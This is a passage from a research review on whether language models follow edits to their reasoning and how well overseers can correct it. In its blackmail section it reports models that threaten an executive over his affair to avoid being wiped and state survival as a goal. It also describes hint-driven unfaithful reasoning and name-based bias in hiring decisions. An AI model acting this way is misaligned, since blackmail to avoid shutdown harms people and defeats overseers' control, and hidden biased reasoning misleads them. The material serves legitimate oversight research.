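As a practical fix, the tool works like the head of an original concept bottleneck model, which receives only the concepts. It has the same drawback, because every error in the structure carries over to the decision. Across all twelve models, accuracy with the tool was almost unchanged on grading (29%, compared with 28% without it), but it fell from 59% to 50% on fact-checking, from 49% to 28% on table verification and from 40% to 30% on code tracing. Malformed tool calls may account for part of the drop.

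In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, a follow-up that Somov co-wrote, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) train small models to write out a graph of calculations, which a program then executes to get the answer. On competition mathematics, these models averaged 19% accuracy, compared with 61% for models trained by similar means to reason in ordinary text, though the researchers warn that models may have memorised many of those problems. On artificially generated word problems, the graph models did better, scoring 59% against 32%. To test faithfulness, the researchers also had models state an answer themselves and rewarded them when it matched the graph's result. They report that these models tended to derive their answers from the graphs.

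### Stronger instructions

Somov and colleagues tested whether models ignored edits because the edits looked like mistakes in the prompt. They warned the model that someone might have altered the structure and told it to trust the structure over the input. In a more forceful version, they called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and told the model it would be judged only on whether it complied.

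Telling models which source to trust helped little on average. Across the twelve models, mean F_Strong on grading rose from 0.46 to 0.48 with either version of the instruction. On fact-checking, it rose from 0.46 to 0.49 with the first and 0.51 with the second. Somov and colleagues take the weak response as further support for the computational explanation, since such an instruction wouldn't help a model apply the rule.

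However, the averages don't show the large differences on fact-checking. With the more forceful instructions, F_Strong rose from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen-3 32B, from 0.46 to 0.65 for Qwen-3 14B and from 0.59 to 0.75 for Llama-3.1 70B. The instructions didn't make the rule easier to apply, so these models must have already been able to apply it in many of the cases where they hadn't followed the edit. A good part of their gap therefore came from which source they relied on.

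Other models got worse, with Qwen-3 8B falling from 0.31 to 0.21 and Qwen3-235B from 0.10 to 0.01. The Qwen3-235B result is hard to interpret because the model's accuracy also dropped to zero, which again suggests unreadable output. The computational explanation therefore fits small models on grading fairly well, but it doesn't fit larger models on code or fact-checking.

### Preference training

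The third attempted fix is to train the model with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, while limiting how far the model drifts from its original behaviour. Somov and colleagues trained two models this way to be more faithful to their structures, and averaged the results over three runs.

For Qwen-3 8B, F_Strong on grading rose from 0.52 to 0.73. The model's grades followed its checklists more closely, but their accuracy stayed at 30%. The gains on table verification (0.19 to 0.26) and code tracing (0.30 to 0.37) were smaller, and F_Strong on fact-checking fell from 0.31 to 0.29. For Llama-3.1 8B, F_Strong on grading barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.29.

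After training, Qwen-3 8B's fact-checking verdicts agreed with its own checklists 93% of the time, but fewer than a third of those cases stayed consistent after the checklist was edited. Training may not have produced this pattern, because the eight-model version of the paper gives the same figures, 0.93 and 0.29, for the model before training.

Training against a faithfulness score also risks turning a model's reasoning into after-the-fact justification. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) applied the same training method to Qwen2.5-7B and examined the reasoning texts whose scores changed most. Some had become more consistent with the answer, but others now justified it after the fact.

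### Which models these results cover

All twelve models have public weights because Somov and colleagues needed to insert an edited structure into the model's own reply, which most closed models don't allow. They also switched off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning mode. With that mode off and "Final grade:" already inserted, a model couldn't count the true entries or comment on a discrepancy before it answered. A model that could write a few lines first might apply the rule more accurately, but it might also notice that the checklist contradicts the input and overrule the checklist.

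*Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) gives some indirect evidence about newer closed models. It tested whether models use definitions that a developer places in the required output format. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so almost perfectly. Several weaker models did not, but all of them except Claude Haiku 4.5 came close when the format required some reasoning before the label. A model can use a developer's definition more easily than it can accept a change to its own checklist, because the definition needn't conflict with anything else in the prompt.

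## How much do edits to free-form reasoning change the answer?

Unlike a marked rubric, which implies one grade, ordinary written reasoning has no fixed rule connecting it to an answer. Researchers who edit such reasoning usually count how often the answer changes or becomes wrong. These rates range from under 5% of edits to about two-thirds, and much of the difference depends on whether the model can reach the answer without the edited step.

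### The 2023 tests

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced tests that later work has borrowed from heavily. Their main model had 175 billion parameters and answered multiple-choice questions from eight datasets, writing about four sentences of reasoning each time. They altered the reasoning in four ways:

- Truncation: they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the model already gave its eventual answer, the remaining sentences had made no difference.
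- Inserted mistakes: a second model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the original model continued from there.
- Paraphrase: a model reworded the reasoning, in case the exact wording carried information that a reader would miss.
- Filler: they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, in case the model only needed the extra computation that a longer text allows.

In one example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% own at least four. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6% but picked 4.67%. The edit clearly affected the answer, but the model didn't strictly follow it, because 6% wasn't among the options.

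They scored each dataset from 0 (no answer changes, wherever the mistake is inserted) to 1 (every answer changes). Algebra word problems scored 0.52, a broad knowledge test 0.21 and easy school science 0.07. The datasets ranked in almost the same order when the reasoning was truncated instead. How much the answers depended on the reasoning had little to do with how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by only 1 point, yet those questions had the second-highest score, 0.31.

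On seven of the eight datasets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, reasoning had less influence when the model was larger or the sums were easier. Lanham and colleagues suggested that a model needs the written reasoning less when it can already answer the question confidently.

Filler didn't improve accuracy and paraphrasing didn't reduce it, but researchers have since revised both tests. A long row of dots is itself a strange input, and Zaman and Srivastava found in 2025 that filler without repetition gives more reliable measurements. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* therefore uses a single "..." instead. The paraphrase result has not held up for reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought.

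### Reasoning models usually recover

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran the largest test on such models in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They used nine open models and 1,157 maths, science and logic problems that all the models had solved. They cut each model's reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes there. The changes included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia, and a sound step written by another model. The model then continued from each altered text eight times, for a total of about 2.9 million continuations.

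In most conditions, the models still answered nearly every problem correctly in at least five of the eight continuations. Early edits did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well. Two 32-billion-parameter models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps interspersed with some of their own reasoning.

Recovery often began with a sentence such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right." About 15% of sentences in unedited reasoning expressed such doubt. The share jumped after an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing instead reduced it to below 8%, because the rewording removed the hedges and the models continued in the same assured style. Accuracy also dropped more consistently than after any other change. The chains that Lanham and colleagues paraphrased were only a few sentences long, so they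 probably contained little self-checking to remove.

Recovery also takes extra text. After a wrong step, eight of the nine models wrote 9% to 32% more than they originally had, and the ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote nearly five times as much.

### Harder problems let errors through

The models could solve all of those problems. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) varied the difficulty. Jia and Mu edited one step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through a correct chain, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. This gave 21,238 continuations for their main model, Gemma-2 9B. Each cell below gives a model's accuracy without edits, then the share of edits after which its answer was wrong.

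| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BBH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 86.5%, 3.9% | 74.8%, 22.3% | 57.9%, 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 55.3%, 12.4% | 40.8%, 62.8% | 40.1%, 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 38.5%, 5.1% | 52.4%, 2.7% | 20.2%, 16.8% |

For the first two models, errors spread more on the datasets where the model is less accurate. The DeepSeek model, the only one of the three with reasoning-specific training, doesn't show this pattern, and errors spread far less often in it. Its figures come from only 1,603 continuations, after a filter that favoured longer chains.

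Jia and Mu changed numbers in the school maths problems but used verbal errors, such as a confident assertion of the wrong answer, in the other two datasets. They then ran the missing combinations on Gemma. Verbal errors in school maths spoiled 6.5% of answers, while changed numbers in a hard arithmetic task spoiled 64.5%. In a statistical model, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of edit for 0.8%.

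I think the type of edit still matters, despite that split. In the same hard arithmetic task, verbal errors spoiled only 18.6% of answers, while changing a number the calculation depended on spoiled over three times as many.

The hard-reasoning figures are also probably too high. Two people checked a random sample by hand and found that errors had spread in 24% of BBH cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. They found 15% on MMLU and none in school maths, so the order is the same but the differences are smaller. The best evidence for an effect of difficulty comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, where the format and the types of edit were constant. Errors spread in 7.5% of cases on high-school psychology and 53.7% on global facts.

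In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted whole flawed arguments instead of single steps. OpenAI's o3 wrote one for each of 7,186 problems, and twelve open models continued from it. A model passed if its outputs with and without the insertion were both coherent, with any change of position explained, and if the insertion changed either the conclusion of its reasoning or its answer. Models passed in 50% of cases overall, but in 24% on code, 28% on maths and 70% on legal questions. They failed mostly because their outputs were incoherent, for instance when a model accepted the flawed argument in its reasoning but gave an answer that didn't follow from it, without explaining why.

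Under the paper's formula for this pass rate, a model fails if it openly rejects the flawed argument and returns to its original answer, because its answer hasn't changed. A high pass rate therefore mostly means that the model openly followed bad reasoning.

Han and colleagues also found that adding reinforcement learning, which mainly rewarded right answers and correct format, lowered the pass rate from 60% to 46% for one 7-billion-parameter model and from 61% to 51% for another. Model size had no consistent effect. The larger gpt-oss model had a slightly lower rate than the smaller one (28% versus 32%), but Qwen3 32B had a much higher rate than Qwen3 8B (73% versus 42%). Part of the Qwen3 difference comes from one task in which the 8B model often wrote no reasoning. Without that task, the 8B model's rate would be about 49%.

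### Four ways to absorb an edit

Suppose a school buys 5 boxes of 12 pens and gives away 18. A model writes "5 × 12 = 60", then "60 − 18 = 42", and answers 42. A researcher changes the 60 in the first line to 50 and lets the model continue. If the error spreads, the model writes "50 − 18 = 32" and answers 32. But it could still answer 42 in any of these ways:

- It recomputes the step. The next line is "5 × 12 − 18 = 42", worked out from the question, and the 50 goes unused.
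- Another line has the same content. An earlier sentence says "that makes 60 pens in all", and the model subtracts 18 from that.
- It repairs the text, writing "Wait, 5 × 12 is 60, not 50."
- It had already settled on 42 before the edited line. It writes "50 − 18 = 32" and answers 42 anyway.

The answer alone doesn't show whether the model silently bypassed an edit or openly corrected it, and the text isn't always much clearer. Jia and Mu had a language model sort the recoveries into these two groups, and the share of silent bypasses ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the instructions they gave it.

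In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence that models can recover silently, reaching the right answer without openly correcting an error in their reasoning. They started the models' reasoning with an arithmetic error, such as "3 + 4 = 6" in a problem about selling eggs. One model reached $20 in its reasoning, then redid the sum in its final answer and gave the correct $18. Three DeepSeek-R1 distilled models recovered silently in 55% to 77% of school maths problems and corrected the error openly in under 6%. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters corrected it openly in 43%.

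When the researchers hid the question, the three DeepSeek models still recovered silently in 41% to 67% of cases. Phan and colleagues conclude that the models weren't simply ignoring the reasoning and solving the problem again. The models do seem not to have worked from the question, but they could still recompute the answer if the reasoning repeated the question's numbers. In the printed example, the reasoning still contained "3 + 4", and the model just added the two numbers again.

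Long reasoning traces often repeat themselves. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) kept only maths problems that models couldn't reliably solve without reasoning, and cut each chain off once it was enough for the right answer. They then deleted steps for as long as the model still answered correctly at least 80% of the time and the shortened text remained plausible to it. When they used the model's activations to choose which steps to delete, 18% to 31% of the steps remained. Deleting in random order left only slightly more, 22% to 33%, which suggests that many of the steps were redundant. Editing any one of them would often leave the answer unchanged.

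Truncating a model's reasoning is the natural way to test whether its answer was settled in advance. If the answer is 42 both with the full reasoning and when a researcher stops the model before the first line, the reasoning wasn't needed to reach it. Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on the two school science datasets and one other set of elementary science questions.

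### Scoring individual steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, score each step in a way that allows for some of this redundancy. Let y\* be the answer that the model gives after its full reasoning, s a step and C the steps before it. The researchers make altered versions, s′ and C′, by slightly changing the numbers. They stop the model right after the step, ask for the result and compare its confidence in y\*:

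N = P(y\* | C, s) − P(y\* | C, s′)

S = P(y\* | C′, s) − P(y\* | C′, s′)

score = (|N| + |S|) / 2

N measures how much the model needs the step when everything before it is intact, and S measures how much the step helps when the earlier numbers are wrong. In an invented example, altering the step lowers confidence from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier numbers are intact and from 0.50 to 0.20 when they are wrong. N is therefore 0.02, S is 0.30, and the score is their average, 0.16. We would have concluded from N alone that the step hardly mattered.

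On a set of competition maths problems, nearly 60% of steps in Qwen3.6-35B scored close to zero (0.005 or less), as did about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the Nemotron model's steps preserved most of its accuracy. Zhao and colleagues call such steps "decorative", which may be too strong. The question stays intact, so a step the model can recompute from it will score low even if the step describes the calculation accurately.

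Zhao and colleagues also found that later steps tend to score higher, whereas Jia and Mu found that early edits do more damage, with errors spreading in 33.5% of cases after an early edit and 22.5% after a late one. The results probably differ because Zhao and colleagues ask for the answer immediately, so an early step has no chance to affect the ones after it. If the model continues, an early error has more steps to spread through. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) similarly reports that a wrong first step usually goes with a wrong final answer, though a hard problem could cause both.

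### When the edit is a correction

The processes that let a model keep a right answer despite a false edit can also make it ignore a correction. Suppose the model misreads the question and thinks each box holds 10 pens. It writes "5 × 10 = 50", and a supervisor changes the line to "5 × 12 = 60". If the model recomputes the step from its misreading, it gets 50 again. If "50 pens in all" appears on another line, the model may subtract from that number. It may also treat the supervisor's edit as an error and reverse it, or answer 32 because it had settled on 32 at the start.

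An overseer needs a model that rejects wrong edits and accepts right ones. But the model has to be able to tell them apart, and when a step needs correcting, it has already got that step wrong at least once.

Phan and colleagues' results show that a model's recovery from planted errors is a poor predictor of its recovery from its own. Their 32-billion-parameter model silently recovered from a planted error in 74% of school maths problems. When no error was planted, its reasoning reached a wrong conclusion in 5.5% of problems, and it still gave the right answer in only about one in eleven of those. The planted errors were mostly in problems the model could solve, while its own errors were in problems it found hard.

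In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) tested whether models could resist bad text by interrupting a model's reasoning with part of its own reasoning about a different question. On maths problems that all 15 models normally solved, the average success rate fell to 74.9%. To test whether models could use good text, they took problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts and began its reasoning with part of a stronger model's. No model solved more than 9.2% of the problems that were this hard for all ten models in this test, but each solved between 20% and 35% of its own set of hard problems.

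This suggests that good text helps less than we might hope, but the two tests use problems of very different difficulty. The guidance was also incomplete, so a model could accept all of it and still fail to finish. General ability also did not predict resistance to bad text. AM-Thinking-32B had the best maths scores of the 15 models but recovered 33.4% of the time, while the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4%.

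Zhao and colleagues' S also measures the effect of something somewhat like a correction, restoring one right step after a series of wrong ones. Nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, which means that |N| and |S| add up to at most 0.01. Restoring the right version of any of these steps therefore changed the model's confidence in its original answer by no more than one percentage point. For some of them, there would have been little to fix, because the model could still work out the answer from the question. In other cases, models wrote a correct check of their own work and still gave the wrong answer that the altered steps implied.

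Where the correction goes also matters. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) found that for two Qwen3 models answering questions from supplied documents, the last line of the reasoning was almost as useful as the full reasoning. When the researchers replaced the right answer in the reasoning with a wrong one, 40% to 64% of previously right answers became wrong across four model sizes, even though the documents were still in the prompt. A supervisor who fixes an early step but leaves the old conclusion further down should therefore expect little change. It would be better to delete everything after the correction and have the model continue from there. *Co-FactChecker* (2026) proposes this kind of editing for professional fact-checkers, as an alternative to giving the model feedback in conversation.

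Supervisors who don't know the right step can try inserting doubt. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports that four open models solved fewer than 40% of problems even when shown where the error was, but that inserted expressions of uncertainty steered them away from wrong paths. von Recum and colleagues found that adding "Wait" after inserted text raised recovery on logic problems by 7 to 21 points when the text was the start of a reasoning chain on another topic, 1 to 3 points when it was a Wikipedia paragraph, and less than 1 point when it was a wrong step. Recovery from wrong steps was already high, so it had little room to improve.

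Corrections that models make unprompted seem more likely to carry through to the final answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) counted about 19 checks of recent steps per trace. When a check led to a correction, the new statement was more likely than the original to be right and to feed into a correct final answer. But the model found these errors itself, and a supervisor is most useful for errors the model can't find.

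## Does a correction work better when the model could have written it itself?

Most of the edits described so far insert text that the model was unlikely to write at that point in its reasoning, such as a handwritten error or a step from another model. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, call these off-policy edits. An on-policy edit uses text that the model produces at that point. They found that on-policy edits changed the outcome far more than off-policy edits in a simulated office where an AI assistant can blackmail an executive. The advantage was less clear in mathematics, and it is hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from the inserted sentences themselves.

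### The blackmail scenario

The model plays Alex, an assistant that handles email at a consulting firm. Its inbox shows that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and replace it with another system. Other emails reveal that Johnson is having an affair and badly wants to hide it. The session starts at 4:53, the chief executive is in a meeting, and only Johnson can stop the wipe.

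Aengus Lynch and colleagues designed the original version in 2025 and observed misbehaviour of this general kind in models from across the AI industry (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026).

Before drafting a threat, some models write sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." An overseer might read such a sentence as the motive and expect that deleting or contradicting it would prevent the threat.

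### Resampling a sentence

Macar and colleagues collected 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open reasoning models. They measured the effect of each sentence as follows:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence.
2. Have the model write 100 new continuations from there, each ending in a final response.
3. Keep the continuations whose first new sentence differs in meaning from the original one.
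4. Compare their outcomes with those of continuations that keep the original sentence.

A separate model sorted the outcomes into six types, ranging from acceptance of the shutdown to explicit blackmail. To compare the two sets, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · log(P(a) / Q(a))

Here P(a) is the share of outcomes of type a without the sentence, and Q(a) is the share with it. The divergence is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they move apart. If there were only two possible outcomes and the blackmail rate went from 50% to 53%, the divergence would be about 0.002. It is never negative, so it doesn't show whether blackmail became more or less common.

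Models often repeat themselves, which complicates this measurement. If someone removes "My survival takes precedence", the model may write "I must prevent the wipe" a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore find the closest match to the removed sentence in the new text, cut the trace there and resample, repeating this until no close match appears. An idea's resilience is the number of rounds it survives. A stricter version of the importance measure uses only continuations in which the idea never returns.

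### Removing the stated motive

Self-preservation statements had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Removing them completely barely changed the outcomes, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003, and adding them made almost no difference to the blackmail rate. Sentences that planned a course of action, such as emailing Johnson a threat to expose the affair, were harder to remove and had a larger effect.

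The result for self-preservation is more convincing than the one for planning. A plan to threaten Johnson almost describes the act. The stricter measure also keeps only continuations in which the plan never comes back, and in those the model will tend to have done something else. This selection should, if anything, exaggerate the effect of self-preservation statements too, yet their measured effect was tiny. The labelling rules should also have increased that effect, because a plan that emphasised survival counted as self-preservation.

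An overseer could therefore correct the stated motive and leave the act unchanged. The threat of replacement may still influence the decision, directly or through other sentences, because the emails about the wipe remain in the prompt. Changing the situation, rather than a sentence about it, did change what the models did. DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment when AI becomes the insider threat* (2025), a law firm's summary of the original study, reports that models acted ethically when the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict over goals.

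Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation statements are mostly rationalisations after the fact, and that their finding challenges the idea that self-preservation drives the blackmail. I find the first claim better supported than the second. They acknowledge that they studied only text and that a model's internal representations may differ from what it writes.

Something that works like a motive can apparently affect a model's decision even if the sentence stating a motive does not. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) tested a different model, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which chose blackmail 22% of the time across a set of similar scenarios. Steering its activations towards a pattern associated with desperation raised that rate, and steering them towards calm lowered it.

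### Sentences from four sources

In the blackmail scenario and a related one about whistleblowing, Macar and colleagues then tried to deter the models by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, considered consequences, suggested alternatives, called for a pause or questioned the approach. Some sentences were handwritten, and others came from another model's reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in a different run. For the on-policy edits, the model wrote candidate sentences at the chosen point, and the researchers selected those closest to the intended meaning.

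The effects of the three kinds of off-policy edit clustered near zero. On-policy edits had much larger effects. For some targets they cut blackmail or whistleblowing by as much as 100%, though a typical edit did less.

The researchers also labeled the text immediately around each insertion "no effect" if the model carried on as before and "plan shift" if it substantially changed its approach. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the inserted sentence but kept to its plan.

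| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan shift | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

Models ignored resampled sentences less often than sentences from other sources. In the blackmail scenario, however, this was mostly because they acknowledged the resampled sentences more often (21.1%, compared with about 10% for the other sources), and they shifted their plans only slightly more often. Off-policy sentences changed the immediate plan in more than 60% of cases, so the models can't simply have been ignoring them, but the final blackmail rate hardly changed.

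One explanation is that a new plan may be no better than the old one. In one example, a model is considering that the wipe requires Johnson's passcode. When the researchers insert "But wait, is this really the right approach?", the model starts to consider exploiting his affair. Another possible explanation is that the model changes course briefly, then returns to the threat.

The advantage of resampling was less consistent on mathematics problems. Resampled sentences had no local effect in 32.3% of cases, compared with 9.2% for handwritten ones, and they shifted the plan less often (55.1% against 64.7%). But they scored slightly higher on a separate scale of local effect (3.84 out of 5 against 3.49). Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. If so, a supervisor who fixes a calculation may have less need to match what the model would have written.

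### Whether the sentence deserves the credit

A model is most likely to write "But is that ethical?" when it is already close to dropping the threat. By selecting such a sentence, the researchers may also select a trace in which the model was turning away from blackmail anyway. The sentence would then reflect the change rather than cause it.

The way language models work rules out one form of this objection. Two traces with identical text are equally likely to end in blackmail, so the model can't have made a hidden decision that accompanies the sentence without affecting the text.

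Selection can still affect what a correction says and where it appears. In one of the paper's examples, the model speculates that Johnson's lover might have his passcode, then writes "However, that's speculative." This responds to a particular idea, whereas a stock phrase such as "But I'm not sure" would fit almost anywhere. A candidate chosen because it expresses doubt might also introduce a different plan. Expressions of doubt are probably easiest to find where the model is undecided, which is also where a small intervention would have the most effect.

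Macar and colleagues report three results that bear on this:

- They repeated the experiment at random positions, having first used the five most influential positions in each trace. On-policy edits still did better. This shows that the result doesn't depend on choosing influential positions, but it doesn't separate a sentence's effect from the effect of selecting it.
- They had an AI agent write sentences with access to the model's token probabilities. These also did less than resampled sentences. The researchers conclude that matching the model's distribution matters more than raw probability, but a critic could equally say that something other than plausibility made the resampled sentences effective.
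- Resampled self-preservation sentences had almost no effect, so selecting from the model's own output doesn't automatically produce a large one. However, if most of the traces were already heading for blackmail, a sentence pointing the same way had little room to change the outcome.

None of these fully answers the objection. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) raises a related problem with an earlier resampling method that Bogdan helped develop. The method doesn't show how one particular sentence affects another, because the model rewrites everything after the cut.

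Sentences the model had written in other runs did little once the researchers moved them to a new context, which suggests that a sentence's fit with the preceding text matters more than who wrote it. If so, an overseer couldn't just reuse a stock of effective sentences, and would have to let the model propose candidates each time and choose one. That requires the model to write the right sentence at least occasionally, which it may never do if it is firmly wrong about a fact.

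### How models react to inserted text

Macar and colleagues, in slides for a 2026 conference, attribute the weakness of off-policy edits to the model treating the text as "not me" or "not relevant" and ignoring or overwriting it. There is some evidence that models process their own text differently. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how widely models spread their probabilities over possible next tokens. Each of five chat models spread them less when reading its own responses than when reading any other model's. The difference was absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest in those of about 70 billion.

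That finding concerns whole responses, and it doesn't explain why a model would return to its old plan after a single sentence it didn't write. Greater uncertainty about the next token could just as easily make the model more likely to change its plan.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether models recognise and resist inserted text. They asked models to make harmless choices, such as between independent games and blockbusters, and kept the questions that a model answered consistently. They then inserted reasoning or replies that favoured the other option. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions as not its own, depending on where they appeared, and it never said this of text it had written. When the inserted text was reasoning, Claude moved back towards its usual preference 48.6% of the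 time.

Recognising an insertion was barely correlated with resisting it (0.08 across models and conditions). Having another model rephrase the inserted reasoning made Anthropic's models much better at recognising it but had little consistent effect on whether they resisted it. In all eight models tested, resistance depended mainly on whether the text opposed the model's preference.

This is a problem for the "not me" explanation. Writing a correction in the model's own style might make it harder to detect without making the model more likely to follow it. Results about preferences for games may not apply to plans to blackmail someone, and for closed models the inserted "reasoning" was part of the visible reply. Even so, a model's existing inclination seems to matter more than whether the text sounds like its own.

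### Hints that spread through the reasoning

All of these edits require a particular sentence to change, and Macar and colleagues tested a case in which there may not be one. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they found a reasoning trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, inserted the first part of that trace, and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times. They repeated this with the trace cut after each successive sentence.

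The more of the trace Macar and colleagues inserted, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, even without the hint. The rate usually rose gradually rather than jumping at a single sentence. "Wait" appeared 30% less often in reasoning written with a hint, which suggests the hint made the model less likely to reconsider. They call this "nudged reasoning", meaning a real but biased process in which hidden information affects many small choices. A supervisor could check each step without finding an obvious falsehood to correct.

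They found something similar when Qwen3 8B decided whether to interview job candidates. Changing the name on a résumé from a stereotypically white man's to a stereotypically Black woman's affected its decisions, and differences in which kinds of sentences appeared statistically accounted for 77.5% of that effect on average. Yet no single kind of sentence changed the chance of an interview by more than 7.5 percentage points.

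In *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, the blogger intentionallydense removed duplicate questions from the original data and repeated the hint experiment, inserting the 14-billion-parameter model's traces into two smaller models. Qwen3-1.7B chose the hinted answer 77% of the time with the full trace and 31% without it. Off-policy text can therefore have a large effect when it supplies a whole line of argument, though a full trace may also state the answer outright.

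The blogger also inserted correct reasoning, which is closer to what an overseer would do. This raised Qwen3-1.7B's share of right answers from 36% to 84%. But on six of the 35 questions in a side-by-side comparison, the model usually stayed wrong, answering correctly only about 23% of the time. Without any inserted reasoning, it had answered those six correctly 5% of the time. On seven other questions, it already tended to answer correctly, and it mostly continued to do so when given misleading reasoning.

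## Do agents act on corrected beliefs about the state of their world?

Agents often don't act on corrected beliefs about the state of their world. An agent can state a fact correctly and then choose an action that the fact rules out. When researchers change a fact in an agent's finished reasoning, its next command usually stays the same, but a sentence naming a different action often changes it. Since a correction can only make a stated belief true, it helps to look first at how agents act on beliefs that are already true.

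### Right beliefs, wrong actions

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured this with a bandit problem, a game in which a player repeatedly presses one of several buttons with unknown average payouts. The player must choose between the button that has paid best so far and less familiar ones that might pay more. Upper confidence bound, a standard strategy, scores each button by its average payout so far plus a bonus that shrinks the more often the player presses it, then picks the button with the highest score.

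The researchers had Gemma 2 27B write out this strategy, calculate the scores and act on them, for 50 rounds in each of 64 games. They counted the model as "knowing" what to do if its calculation gave the highest score to the right button. They called a choice optimal if the button had the highest score of all, and greedy if it had the highest score only among the buttons tried so far. The calculation was right 87% of the time. In those cases, the model pressed the optimal button 21% of the time and the greedy one 58%. Correcting the other 13% of calculations would have done little to improve its choices, unless the model followed corrected scores much more often than its own.

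The main problem seems to have been a bias against untried buttons. When every button was tried at the start, the same model performed nearly as well as the standard strategy. Reinforcement learning also made a much smaller version of the model try more of the buttons.

More recent models show a gap too. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,076 tasks. Some tasks needed external tools, such as a live weather service, some needed none, and some were mixed. The researchers asked each model which tools a task required, then recorded which tools it called when working freely on the task in a separate run. On mixed tasks, GPT-5.5 named the right tools but used the wrong ones in 57% of cases, and got both right in 14%. On tasks that needed no tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning correctly said so but called a tool anyway in 42% of cases.

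The problem was less harmful than these figures suggest. GPT-5.5 still completed 85% of the mixed tasks, and Claude completed 96% of the tasks that needed no tools, so many of the "wrong" actions were only unnecessary tool calls. These models also gave their judgements in a separate run and couldn't see them when they acted, whereas Gemma had just written out its scores.

Reasoning reduced Qwen3-235B's failures to act on what it knew when tasks needed tools, but increased them when tasks didn't. On tasks that needed tools, the standard version knew the right tools but didn't use them correctly in 44% of cases, compared with 4% for the reasoning version. On tasks that needed none, the equivalent figures were 2% and 20%. There is a similar gap between knowledge and action in medical triage, where models make errors although researchers can decode the relevant knowledge from their activations.

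### Reasoning before each command

In the file-lock task, Mouseli and Moayedi could check an agent's beliefs and commands against the true state at every step. The agent has up to eight commands, one per turn, to archive whichever of three logs are unlocked, and it must also leave a separate file, report.txt, locked at the end. The opening message lists every lock. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job switches the lock on a random file and announces which file, but not whether it is now locked. The agent has to work that out from the history, which stays in its prompt.

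The violation rate is the percentage of move and delete attempts that target a locked file, counting only attempts on files still in the original folder. Qwen3-8B's rate was 22.8% without reasoning and 1.4% to 2.3% when it reasoned before each command, depending on how much of its earlier writing it could still see. Qwen3.5-9B's rate was 15.2% without reasoning and 3.4% to 4.8% with it. Qwen3-8B completed about 75% of episodes with reasoning and 44% without, so avoiding the task doesn't explain its lower violation rate.

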